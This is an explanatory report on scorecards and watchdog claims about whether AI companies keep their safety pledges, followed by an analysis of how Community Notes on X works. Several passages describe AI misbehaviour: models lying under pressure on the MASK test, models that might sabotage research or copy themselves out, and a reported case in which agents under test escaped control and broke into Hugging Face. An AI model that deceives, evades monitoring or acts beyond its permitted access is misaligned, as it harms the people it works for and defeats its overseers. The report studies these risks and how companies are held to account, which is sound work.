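OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic followed with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%, then Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. Apple came last with four indicators, or 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average in the final version is 53.3%. Every company earned a yes for reporting what its models can do, which also helps promote them, and none earned one for helping citizens understand the technology.

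The six highest scorers are the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. The commitment on information sharing covers non-public information, which outsiders can't see being shared, so the scorers accepted Forum membership as evidence on two indicators. Those indicators add 6.7 percentage points to each member's score, which leaves most of the 34-point gap unexplained. The members may have done more, or had more staff to write about it.

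Companies scored worst on security for model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two of the three indicators each. The final version also gives an average of 22.9% for this commitment because it scores Palantir in two ways. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models, so the pledge to protect their weights hardly applied to it. The detailed tables therefore credit it automatically with all three indicators, which gives the 22.9% average. The headline figures include it among the 11 companies at zero, which gives 17%. Palantir's total score is 47% under the first method and 37% under the second.

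Automatic credit for pledges that don't apply had a bigger effect on scores for the commitment to label AI-made images and audio. Fourteen companies got full marks for it, many of them because they made no such models. Anthropic, for example, received four automatic yeses, worth 13.3 percentage points, as much as Apple's total score. The eight companies that made image or audio models averaged 83.9%, so scores were high even without the automatic credit.

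The total also depends on how many indicators the researchers used for each commitment. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Wang and colleagues also report averages that weight each commitment equally. With equal weights, the overall average drops to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, but OpenAI stays first and Apple last.

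### What a zero means

The method's main weakness is that a zero can mean two very different things. Suppose four companies have all promised to keep model weights in a secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and restrict access to staff who need it. Each promise is one indicator.

| Company | What it does | What it publishes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | All three | A detailed description | 3 out of 3 |
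| Birch | All three | Nothing | 0 out of 3 |
| Cedar | None of them | Nothing | 0 out of 3 |
| Doum | None of them | A detailed but false description | 3 out of 3 |

Alder and Birch kept their promises, and Cedar and Doum broke theirs. But the scores group Alder with Doum and Birch with Cedar, because they depend on whether a company publishes. False descriptions as complete as Doum's are probably rare, since an employee could expose them. Companies like Birch, which keep their promises without publishing, may be common, because security teams have good reasons to keep quiet.

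Nvidia's zero on the indicator for detecting insider threats is hard to interpret. According to Wang and colleagues, the company offers its customers services for detecting such threats, but they gave it a zero because it had not clearly disclosed that it uses such detection itself. It would be odd if Nvidia didn't use it, but the scorers were right not to assume so. Google also got a zero on this indicator because nothing it had published clearly tied such a programme to Gemini, its flagship model.

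The 17% average for weight security is therefore a minimum. Eight of the 48 judgements (three indicators for each of 16 companies) were yes. If everything the companies published was true, they had done at least eight of these 48 things and may have done all of them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but defend the rule. They argue that the companies made these promises in public, with much talk of trust and transparency, so it is reasonable to judge them on what they disclose. They also think most companies could publish more without harming security or profits. For each weight-security indicator, at least one company had published evidence that it met the indicator, so some disclosure was evidently possible without helping thieves steal the weights.

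This is a good argument for publishing more, but a company's silence doesn't necessarily mean it broke a promise, since only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything. The scores are best read as the share of each company's promises for which it has offered public evidence. The paper's title overstates what they measure by referring to whether companies "make good" on their commitments.

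Their three recommendations to policymakers follow closely from the trouble they had with scoring:

- Commitments should be precise, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had reached it.
- They should fit the company's role, so that a company that trains no large models doesn't promise to guard their weights.
- They should let the public check them. A company could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing, listing what it did for each commitment and whether it would have done the same anyway.

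The researchers cite Anthropic's page matching its actions to its promises as a good example of a company tracking its own commitments. The White House commitments were missing from that page for part of 2025, so a company's own tracker evidently needs outside copies too.

### What the other scorecards grade

Five other projects publish grades that people often cite as evidence of whether AI companies keep their word. Only one, the Seoul Tracker, deals mainly with that question. The Midas Project (2025) set it up to check the safety frameworks that 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit. It graded the policies as written and, where it had evidence, as carried out. On 19 February 2025, it reported that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

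SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades the text of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of them with 65 criteria that SaferAI adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment, with five steps in between. A company scores higher for writing "we will" pause than "we may consider" pausing. One criterion is that the company states the largest risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

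SaferAI grades the promise itself, on whether it covers the right things and is firm enough to hold a company to. A company could get the top score and then ignore its framework, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that their criteria reward a company for having a threshold or an auditor, even if the threshold is far too high or the auditor isn't competent. They did find, however, that much of the language is too vague for anyone to establish whether a company has kept its pledge.

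The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a much wider scope. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, including current harms, governance and plans for avoiding existential catastrophe. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the panel evidence on 37 indicators. Only a few of these concern pledges, and just one covers the Seoul commitments. Others include military use of AI and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

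Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure by 13 companies on 100 indicators. Counting silence against a company makes the White House scores ambiguous, but it is correct for this index because a company that publishes nothing about a topic isn't transparent about it, whatever it does in private.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scores seven companies against his own view of what they should be doing. On sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. On planning for dangerous capabilities, he gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%.

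| Scorecard | Who runs it | What it grades | Latest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments study | Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their 2023 pledges | October 2025, with evidence to December 2024 |
| Seoul Tracker | The Midas Project | The safety frameworks that 16 companies promised in Seoul | February 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices as a whole | July 2026, with evidence to 3 June 2026 |
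| SaferAI ratings | Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI | The text of 12 safety frameworks | December 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford CRFM | How much 13 companies disclose | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Seven companies' practices, against one researcher's standards | July 2025, from a saved copy |

The AI Safety Index does the most to make up for what companies don't publish. Its evidence includes safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that outsiders can run on a model, so a company can't raise those results by improving what it publishes. The institute also sends companies a survey of 34 questions on matters they rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it for the 2026 edition, and all five ranked above the four companies that didn't.

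Some of the difference in scores may again reflect how much companies disclose, because answering the survey earns credit on one indicator and supplies evidence for others. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer it. The answers are self-reported.

Readers can retrace some projects' judgements much more easily than others. SaferAI published a score, a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the panel's average grades, but each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven experts agreed on a C or were split between B and D.

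### Do they rank the same companies alike?

The scorecards broadly agree, at least on which companies rank at the top and bottom. The table below includes the large companies that appear in at least two of the three scorecards with full published totals. The AI Safety Index score is an average on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | White House pledges | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI |
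|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Microsoft | 73% | not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | not graded | 18% |
| xAI | did not sign | F (0.65) | 16% |
| Nvidia | 50% | not graded | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | not graded | 8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three scorecards. For the eight companies with both a White House score and a SaferAI score, the rank correlation between the two is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Anthropic and OpenAI swap places between these two scorecards, but they are one indicator apart on the White House pledges and one percentage point apart at SaferAI, so we can't conclude much from either order.

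Scorecards can give the same company very different scores because they use different standards. Anthropic got 80% from Wang and colleagues, who gave a point for any step that met a minimum standard, but 34% from SaferAI, whose criteria come from industries that have managed serious hazards for decades. Even a company that matched the best existing practice on every SaferAI criterion would score only 54%. A score of 34% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the criteria.

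The most informative disagreement between scorecards is over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. The AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, as did AI Lab Watch, which gave it 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to what each project assesses. Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could lead to a catastrophe and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two projects also count safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

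The 2026 AI Safety Index supports this explanation. It grades safety frameworks as a separate domain, where Google DeepMind and Meta nearly tie, with a C and a C-. Google DeepMind's overall lead comes from other domains, such as information sharing, where it has a B- and Meta a D+. However, the four indicators in the frameworks domain have the same names as SaferAI's four categories, so the two projects evidently share a way of thinking about frameworks and aren't fully independent.

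That caution also applies to the scorecards' agreement about which companies rank highest. All three draw heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot. Because they rely on similar documents, the scorecards could easily agree on a ranking and all be wrong about what happens inside the companies.

At least one indicator in the AI Safety Index puts companies that release their model weights at a disadvantage. It concerns how well a company prevents people from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. This may have counted against Mistral, which came last and has released the weights of many of its models. But Mistral also got Fs for governance and for its safety framework, and a company can publish a framework and a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its weights.

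Some graders have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes. Nothing suggests that they favoured G42, but a framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally match SaferAI's idea of a good one, so third place is weak evidence that G42 is unusually careful. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

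### Changes from one edition to the next

Repeated scorecards should show whether companies are improving, but a small change in score can look dramatic when it changes a company's grade or rank. OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index fell from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but fourth to eighth place were all within 0.2 points of each other in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), so small changes in score could have reordered them. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh is more meaningful because its score nearly halved, from 1.17 to 0.65, and its grades dropped in four of the six domains.

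Changes in the criteria can have a larger effect on scores. Stanford University (2025) reported that the average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. For the 2025 edition, the researchers also replaced some indicators, made others stricter and graded four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. The two averages therefore can't establish that companies became more secretive, though they may well have.

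A company's grade can also rise after it drops a promise. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, although in February 2026 it had dropped its promise to stop training a model that it couldn't make safe. The Future of Life Institute criticised the change and recommended reversing it. But the experts were grading the whole framework, which they also found comparatively detailed and which includes commitments to outside audits. Because the grade combines all of this, readers have to check the text of the report to find out whether Anthropic kept its word.

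### Which scores are still current

Of the six projects, only the AI Safety Index has scores based on evidence from 2026. The Future of Life Institute publishes it twice a year and keeps most indicators the same. The transparency index is annual. SaferAI has produced several rounds of ratings, including one in July 2025 that found even Anthropic's risk management far from strong, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The White House study was done only once, and its evidence was more than nine months old when the study was published.

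Old scores can mislead when companies revise their policies. Stelling and colleagues ranked the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy first, but Anthropic has since replaced it. The Midas Project intended to update its Seoul Tracker as companies published and revised their frameworks, but the results it announced in February 2025 predate xAI's final framework, which came out that August. AI Lab Watch depends on one person's time and interest.

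All six scores predate the White House accord of September 2026, so none yet covers the promises due this month and next.

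## What happens when a watchdog says a company broke its own safety policy?

Scorecards come out at most twice a year, long after many of the releases they grade. Watchdogs work faster and make narrower claims, typically that a company broke one sentence of its policy when it released a particular model. The Midas Project, the nonprofit behind the Seoul Tracker, has made such claims against xAI, Google and, twice, OpenAI. The companies' own documents support some of these claims much better than others.

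### How Watchtower works

For each alleged violation on its Watchtower dashboard, the Midas Project starts with a requirement for new models in a company's safety framework, such as a test or a safeguard. It compares that requirement with the model's system card and other launch documents, and sometimes questions the company. It then publishes an analysis, which is its own interpretation of the documents rather than a ruling.

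The Midas Project is also an advocacy group that argues AI companies shouldn't write the standards they are judged by. It favours an independent body like the one that writes American accounting rules, and every broken promise it finds supports that argument. Its labels can also go further than its evidence. An overview of its findings puts the disputes over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think under the heading "Evading the rules", which implies an intention that public documents can't establish. For both reasons, it is worth checking its findings against what the companies wrote.

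### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework and planned to update it within three months, but the update took six. On 20 August, xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework, which included an unusually definite condition for deploying a model, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. In an example from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model about the mammoths without the marketing role. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no without the role, it has lied.

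xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the new coding model. xAI ran the test on the final version, so the score applies to the model that customers received.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that the limit made no exception for a model's abilities or intended use. The Midas Project also treats the release as a violation. It adds that the risk of losing control of an AI system is arguably greater with coding agents, which act on a computer, than with chatbots.

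xAI never directly acknowledged a breach, but it had given its reasons in the model card. It didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so it thought the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also rated the overall risk as low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking. Elsewhere in the card, however, xAI explained that it had run its general safety tests because people could use the model for ordinary chat. It had not replied to the criticism when Stein-Perlman reposted *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* a week later.

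The documents settle nearly everything in this case, because they show that the score was over the limit and that the limit had no exception for coding models. xAI's best defence would be that all the thresholds were optional, which could be what the framework's introduction means when it describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize". xAI doesn't seem to have argued this, and if it were true, the framework would have promised very little.

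It is much less clear that the breach put anyone in danger. Stein-Perlman, a harsh critic of xAI, thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because it measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, not whether it pursues goals of its own. He also thinks 50% would be far too high a limit even for a good test.

The Midas Project reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, but calls this an "honesty rate", evidently by mistake. In December 2025, xAI (2025) kept the same limit in a new framework written to comply with SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding in California. xAI (2026) dropped the limit in the next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026. That version no longer mentions MASK and makes release depend on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In it, xAI also promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic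 risk category", but the document contains no tiers. The same sentence appears word for word in a framework that OpenAI published in May, which does contain tiers.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in the wrong column

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The dispute over it is about where a condition appears in a table. For each dangerous capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the level that triggers action, the risk, and the safeguards. The entry for "High" cybersecurity capability, in shortened form, is this:

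| Capability | Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale | Attackers could launch many more attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could also undermine its handling of every other risk | Security controls; safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment |

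Safeguards against misalignment protect a company from its own model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. The disputed safeguards therefore concern OpenAI's own use of the model more than its sale to the public.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026. It wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. The card described many safeguards against malicious users. For internal use, OpenAI had a system that monitored the model's activity but couldn't stop harm as it happened. The company acknowledged that this monitoring was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

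Five days later, Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already defended itself in the system card, calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

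The table's last column supports the Midas Project's position, because that column requires the safeguards without mentioning autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to the Midas Project, the AI commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same conclusion.

OpenAI's reading also has support in the text. The middle column mentions autonomy in the only passage that explains how a misaligned model could do harm. OpenAI also wrote that it chooses safeguards by first working out how a risk could arise in a particular deployment. One possible argument it lists for why a misaligned model is safe is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously.

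But even on this reading, OpenAI needed good grounds for believing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it wrote that it had no robust tests for this. The results it had were mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, which OpenAI thought suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the AI security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage cyber operations, it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but it didn't take the same precaution with autonomy, which it was less able to measure.

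The Midas Project also objected that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This objection is hard to answer. OpenAI may well be right about what it originally intended, but it published that explanation in the system card for the model whose compliance depends on it.

The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. *Fortune* revised Nolan's article on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to show that the company disputed the allegation. OpenAI promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions of the framework, and wrote that it was speeding up work on internal safeguards and on ways to measure autonomy.

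### Google's updated Deep Think

The case against Google relies more on inference. The Midas Project quotes Google's Frontier Safety Framework as committing the company to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

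The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. By the group's account, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google was citing evaluations of an older one.

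The jump in the score is public, and most people would call it a material increase in performance. But some of the increase may have come from longer reasoning time, so a comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer than one with Gemini 3 Pro. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure dangerous abilities, although a model that reasons much better could plausibly be better at dangerous tasks too.

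Google may also have kept its promise without publishing anything, because the sentence the Midas Project quotes commits it to run evaluations, not to release them. Google's second answer was that it had run them. The two answers are awkward together, but a company could reasonably think its old evaluations were enough and still run more to be safe. The release date of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that the Midas Project may be right about the underlying model, but doesn't prove it. Google's internal test records would settle whether it kept the promise. The Midas Project reports no admission by Google and no change to Google's framework.

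### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, intended to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It covers four categories of risk and rates how dangerous a model is in tiers from one to three. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI committed to giving every new model a tier in all four categories.

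OpenAI's actual wording is looser. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches, but did not expressly promise to publish the tier it assigned.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards gave tiers or had sections for the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. On 14 September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow them.

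OpenAI again replied it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as explaining how its practices align with legal requirements.

A comparison of the new framework with the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework shows how much information was missing:

| Risk category | Tiers in the new framework | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework |
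|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Cybersecurity; High and Critical closely match tiers 2 and 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biological and chemical; High and Critical closely match tiers 2 and 3 |
| Harmful manipulation | None described | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk |

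The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks. OpenAI defined tier 3 in almost the same words as Critical, so a reader who knows Astra's rating can work out its tier. OpenAI could hardly have assigned a tier for manipulation because it had not described any manipulation tiers.

The allegation is strongest on loss of control. The tiers for this category describe whether a model can deceive its developers and escape monitoring, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate either ability. OpenAI could argue that the tiers were exploratory and not yet practicable to use. But it wrote in the new framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, so it should have had an assessment to publish. OpenAI could answer this part of the allegation by pointing to a report that contains the assessment, since the wording doesn't require the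 assessment to be in the system card.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a separate matter, the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. A ruling on the attack wouldn't necessarily settle whether OpenAI should have published the tiers.

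Part of the state's argument resembles a Watchtower finding. The California Attorney General contrasts OpenAI's assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control with its alleged failure to notice that agents had escaped. But the state could also demand evidence from the company. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Midas Project could not have found the undisclosed incidents by comparing published frameworks with system cards.

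### Why some allegations were easier to establish

xAI's promise left the least room for argument because it contained a number and named a test. People could still disagree about whether the breach mattered, but not about whether 71.9 is more than 50. Phrases like "material increase" and "where appropriate and practicable" require someone to make a judgement, and in these cases the company made it. OpenAI's cybersecurity rule was disputed for another reason. Each phrase in it is fairly clear, but the condition about autonomy is next to the risk and missing from the safeguard.

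A precise promise isn't necessarily important, however. xAI's limit was easy to check but was a weak indicator of whether a model was dangerous. The misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex probably mattered more, but disputes about them were much harder to settle.

The Midas Project could make these allegations quickly partly because none of them required leaked documents. It publicly accused OpenAI five days after the GPT-5.3-Codex system card came out. It was apparently questioning Google within a week of the Deep Think update, and it complained about Astra less than two weeks after the model's debut. The GPT-5.6 preview had been out for about three months by then, but a missing section is probably harder to notice than a bad score.

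This method works only when companies publish the evidence, so a company that publishes less is harder to accuse. Besides its limit on dishonesty, xAI's August 2025 framework required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Stein-Perlman noted that xAI didn't report whether it had met this second limit, so critics could catch the company only on the dishonesty limit, for which it had published a score. Similarly, much of the case against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex came from the company's frank description of what its monitoring couldn't do.

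Launch documents can also change after a release. Stein-Perlman found that on 21 or 22 August 2025, xAI removed a reference to testing by the UK AI Security Institute from its Grok 4 model card but left the label "Last updated: August 20" unchanged.

### What the companies changed

Nothing suggests that any of the three companies withdrew a model because of these allegations. When they responded, they mostly changed their policies' wording or promised to. xAI removed its limit ten months after exceeding it, and OpenAI said it would clarify its rule. Neither company necessarily did this to avoid a watchdog's scrutiny. For example, xAI's 2026 framework uses the terminology of the European code of practice, so xAI may have rewritten it mainly to meet European requirements.

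The only possible sign of better conduct is Grok 4.1 Thinking's score of 49%. xAI may have made its models more honest after the criticism, or trained this one just enough to pass the test.

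## How well does crowd checking work on Community Notes, and would it work for company pledges?

The allegations against xAI, Google and OpenAI came mainly from one advocacy group, which can read only so many documents and which companies can dismiss as biased. Crowd verification might help with both problems, because many volunteers do the checking and a fixed rule combines their judgements. The largest example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. X shows a correction to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

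Community Notes slow the spread of the posts they appear on. But about nine in ten notes are never shown, and the rest often appear after most of the sharing is over. For AI pledges, a crowd could do much of the searching and comparing that trackers do, but it couldn't find out what happens inside a company.

### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. At first a simple majority decided which notes were published, so whichever political camp supplied more raters could publish its own notes and block the other side's. The platform switched to a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between camps, on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

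The algorithm tries to predict every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean covers the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) defines leniency as how readily a particular rater does so. Viewpoints are positions on a scale centered on zero. The software infers them from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, by giving similar numbers to people who rate the same notes alike. Multiplying a rater's viewpoint by a note's gives a positive number when both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and a negative number when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note's helpfulness is the approval left over after the formula accounts for this side-taking.

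The software chooses all these numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. It also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoints. When either could explain a note's approval, the software therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes rules that require a note to have a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

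Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 80 from the plus camp and 20 from the minus camp. Ignoring the penalty for now, the results are these:

| | "Helpful" from the plus camp (80 raters) | "Helpful" from the minus camp (20 raters) | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
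|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula must produce 1 for the plus camp and 0 for the minus camp, which it does with 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. For note B, it must produce 0.8 for both camps, which it does with 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and no contribution from viewpoint. A majority rule would publish both notes, but X would publish only note B.

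Note A's 80% approval mostly reflects who rated it. If each camp had supplied the same number of raters, note A's approval would have been 50%, and note B's would still have been 80%. Subtracting the overall mean of 0.3 from these rates gives the 0.2 and 0.5 in the table.

The penalty on helpfulness also means a note needs more ratings before it can appear. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has about the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero to every note. With 100 real ratings, note B's score drops from 0.5 to 0.46, which is still enough. With fewer than 36 ratings in the same proportions, it would score below 0.40 and stay hidden. This keeps X from publishing a note because a few friends liked it, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

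X has since added other models to this one, including some for particular topics and groups of users. The newest, from late 2025, can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has initially assessed them. Notes must also pass further checks, such as a minimum margin of favourable over unfavourable ratings. A note that passes appears after a short delay. X can still stop showing it until two weeks after it was written, when its status becomes permanent.

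### What a note does to a post

Posts that receive notes were usually more popular to begin with, so researchers can't simply compare them with other posts. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues instead used synthetic controls. For each post with a note, they combined posts without notes, weighting them so that their reposts together matched the real post's until the note appeared. They then measured how many fewer reposts the real post received after the note than the weighted combination did.

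Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a method called difference-in-differences. They matched each post that had a note to a similar post without one, and compared how much reposting of each changed after the note appeared. They later published updated figures, which are in the abstract on JLU Giessen's *BWL XI*. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) also used difference-in-differences, on a database of about 285,000 notes.

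| Study | Posts or notes studied | Reposts after the note appeared | Effect over the post's whole life | Deletion by the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | 40,078 posts | 46.1% fewer | About 12% fewer reposts | – |
| Chuai and colleagues, updated | 237,180 posts | 61.2% fewer | 14.9% less engagement | Odds 94.3% higher |
| Renault and colleagues | About 285,000 notes | Almost half as many | Depends on timing | Probability 80% higher |
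| University of Rochester | 264,600 posts | – | – | 32% more likely |

Across the studies, reposting falls by roughly half once a note is up, but the effect over a post's whole life is much smaller because the note usually comes late. In the 2024 version of their study, Chuai and colleagues found that half of the reposts a typical post without a note got in its first 36 hours came within the first 5.75 hours. Only 13.5% of the notes that ever appeared were up by then. They estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1%. Notes that took more than 24 hours to appear made no statistically significant difference to the total.

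Even the smaller figures cover only posts that got a note. Most misleading posts never get one, so the effect on misinformation across X must be smaller still.

Some authors delete a post once it has a note. This effect is the most relevant to companies because it changes the behaviour of whoever made the claim. Estimates range from 32% to 94.3%, although the studies that produced those two figures used the same basic method. They compared posts whose notes scored just above 0.4 and were visible to the public with posts whose notes scored just below 0.4 and were visible only to volunteers. Posts on either side of that threshold should otherwise be very similar, so a jump in deletions there is probably due to the note being public. Chuai and colleagues switched to this method for deletions because X's data showed whether a post had been deleted but not when.

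Part of the difference arises because Chuai and colleagues report odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In their 2024 data, users had deleted 9.8% of the posts that had no public note, so the odds of deletion were about 0.11. Raising those odds by 94.3% gives 0.21, or a probability of 17.4%. That is about 78% higher than 9.8%, close to the 80% that Renault and colleagues found.

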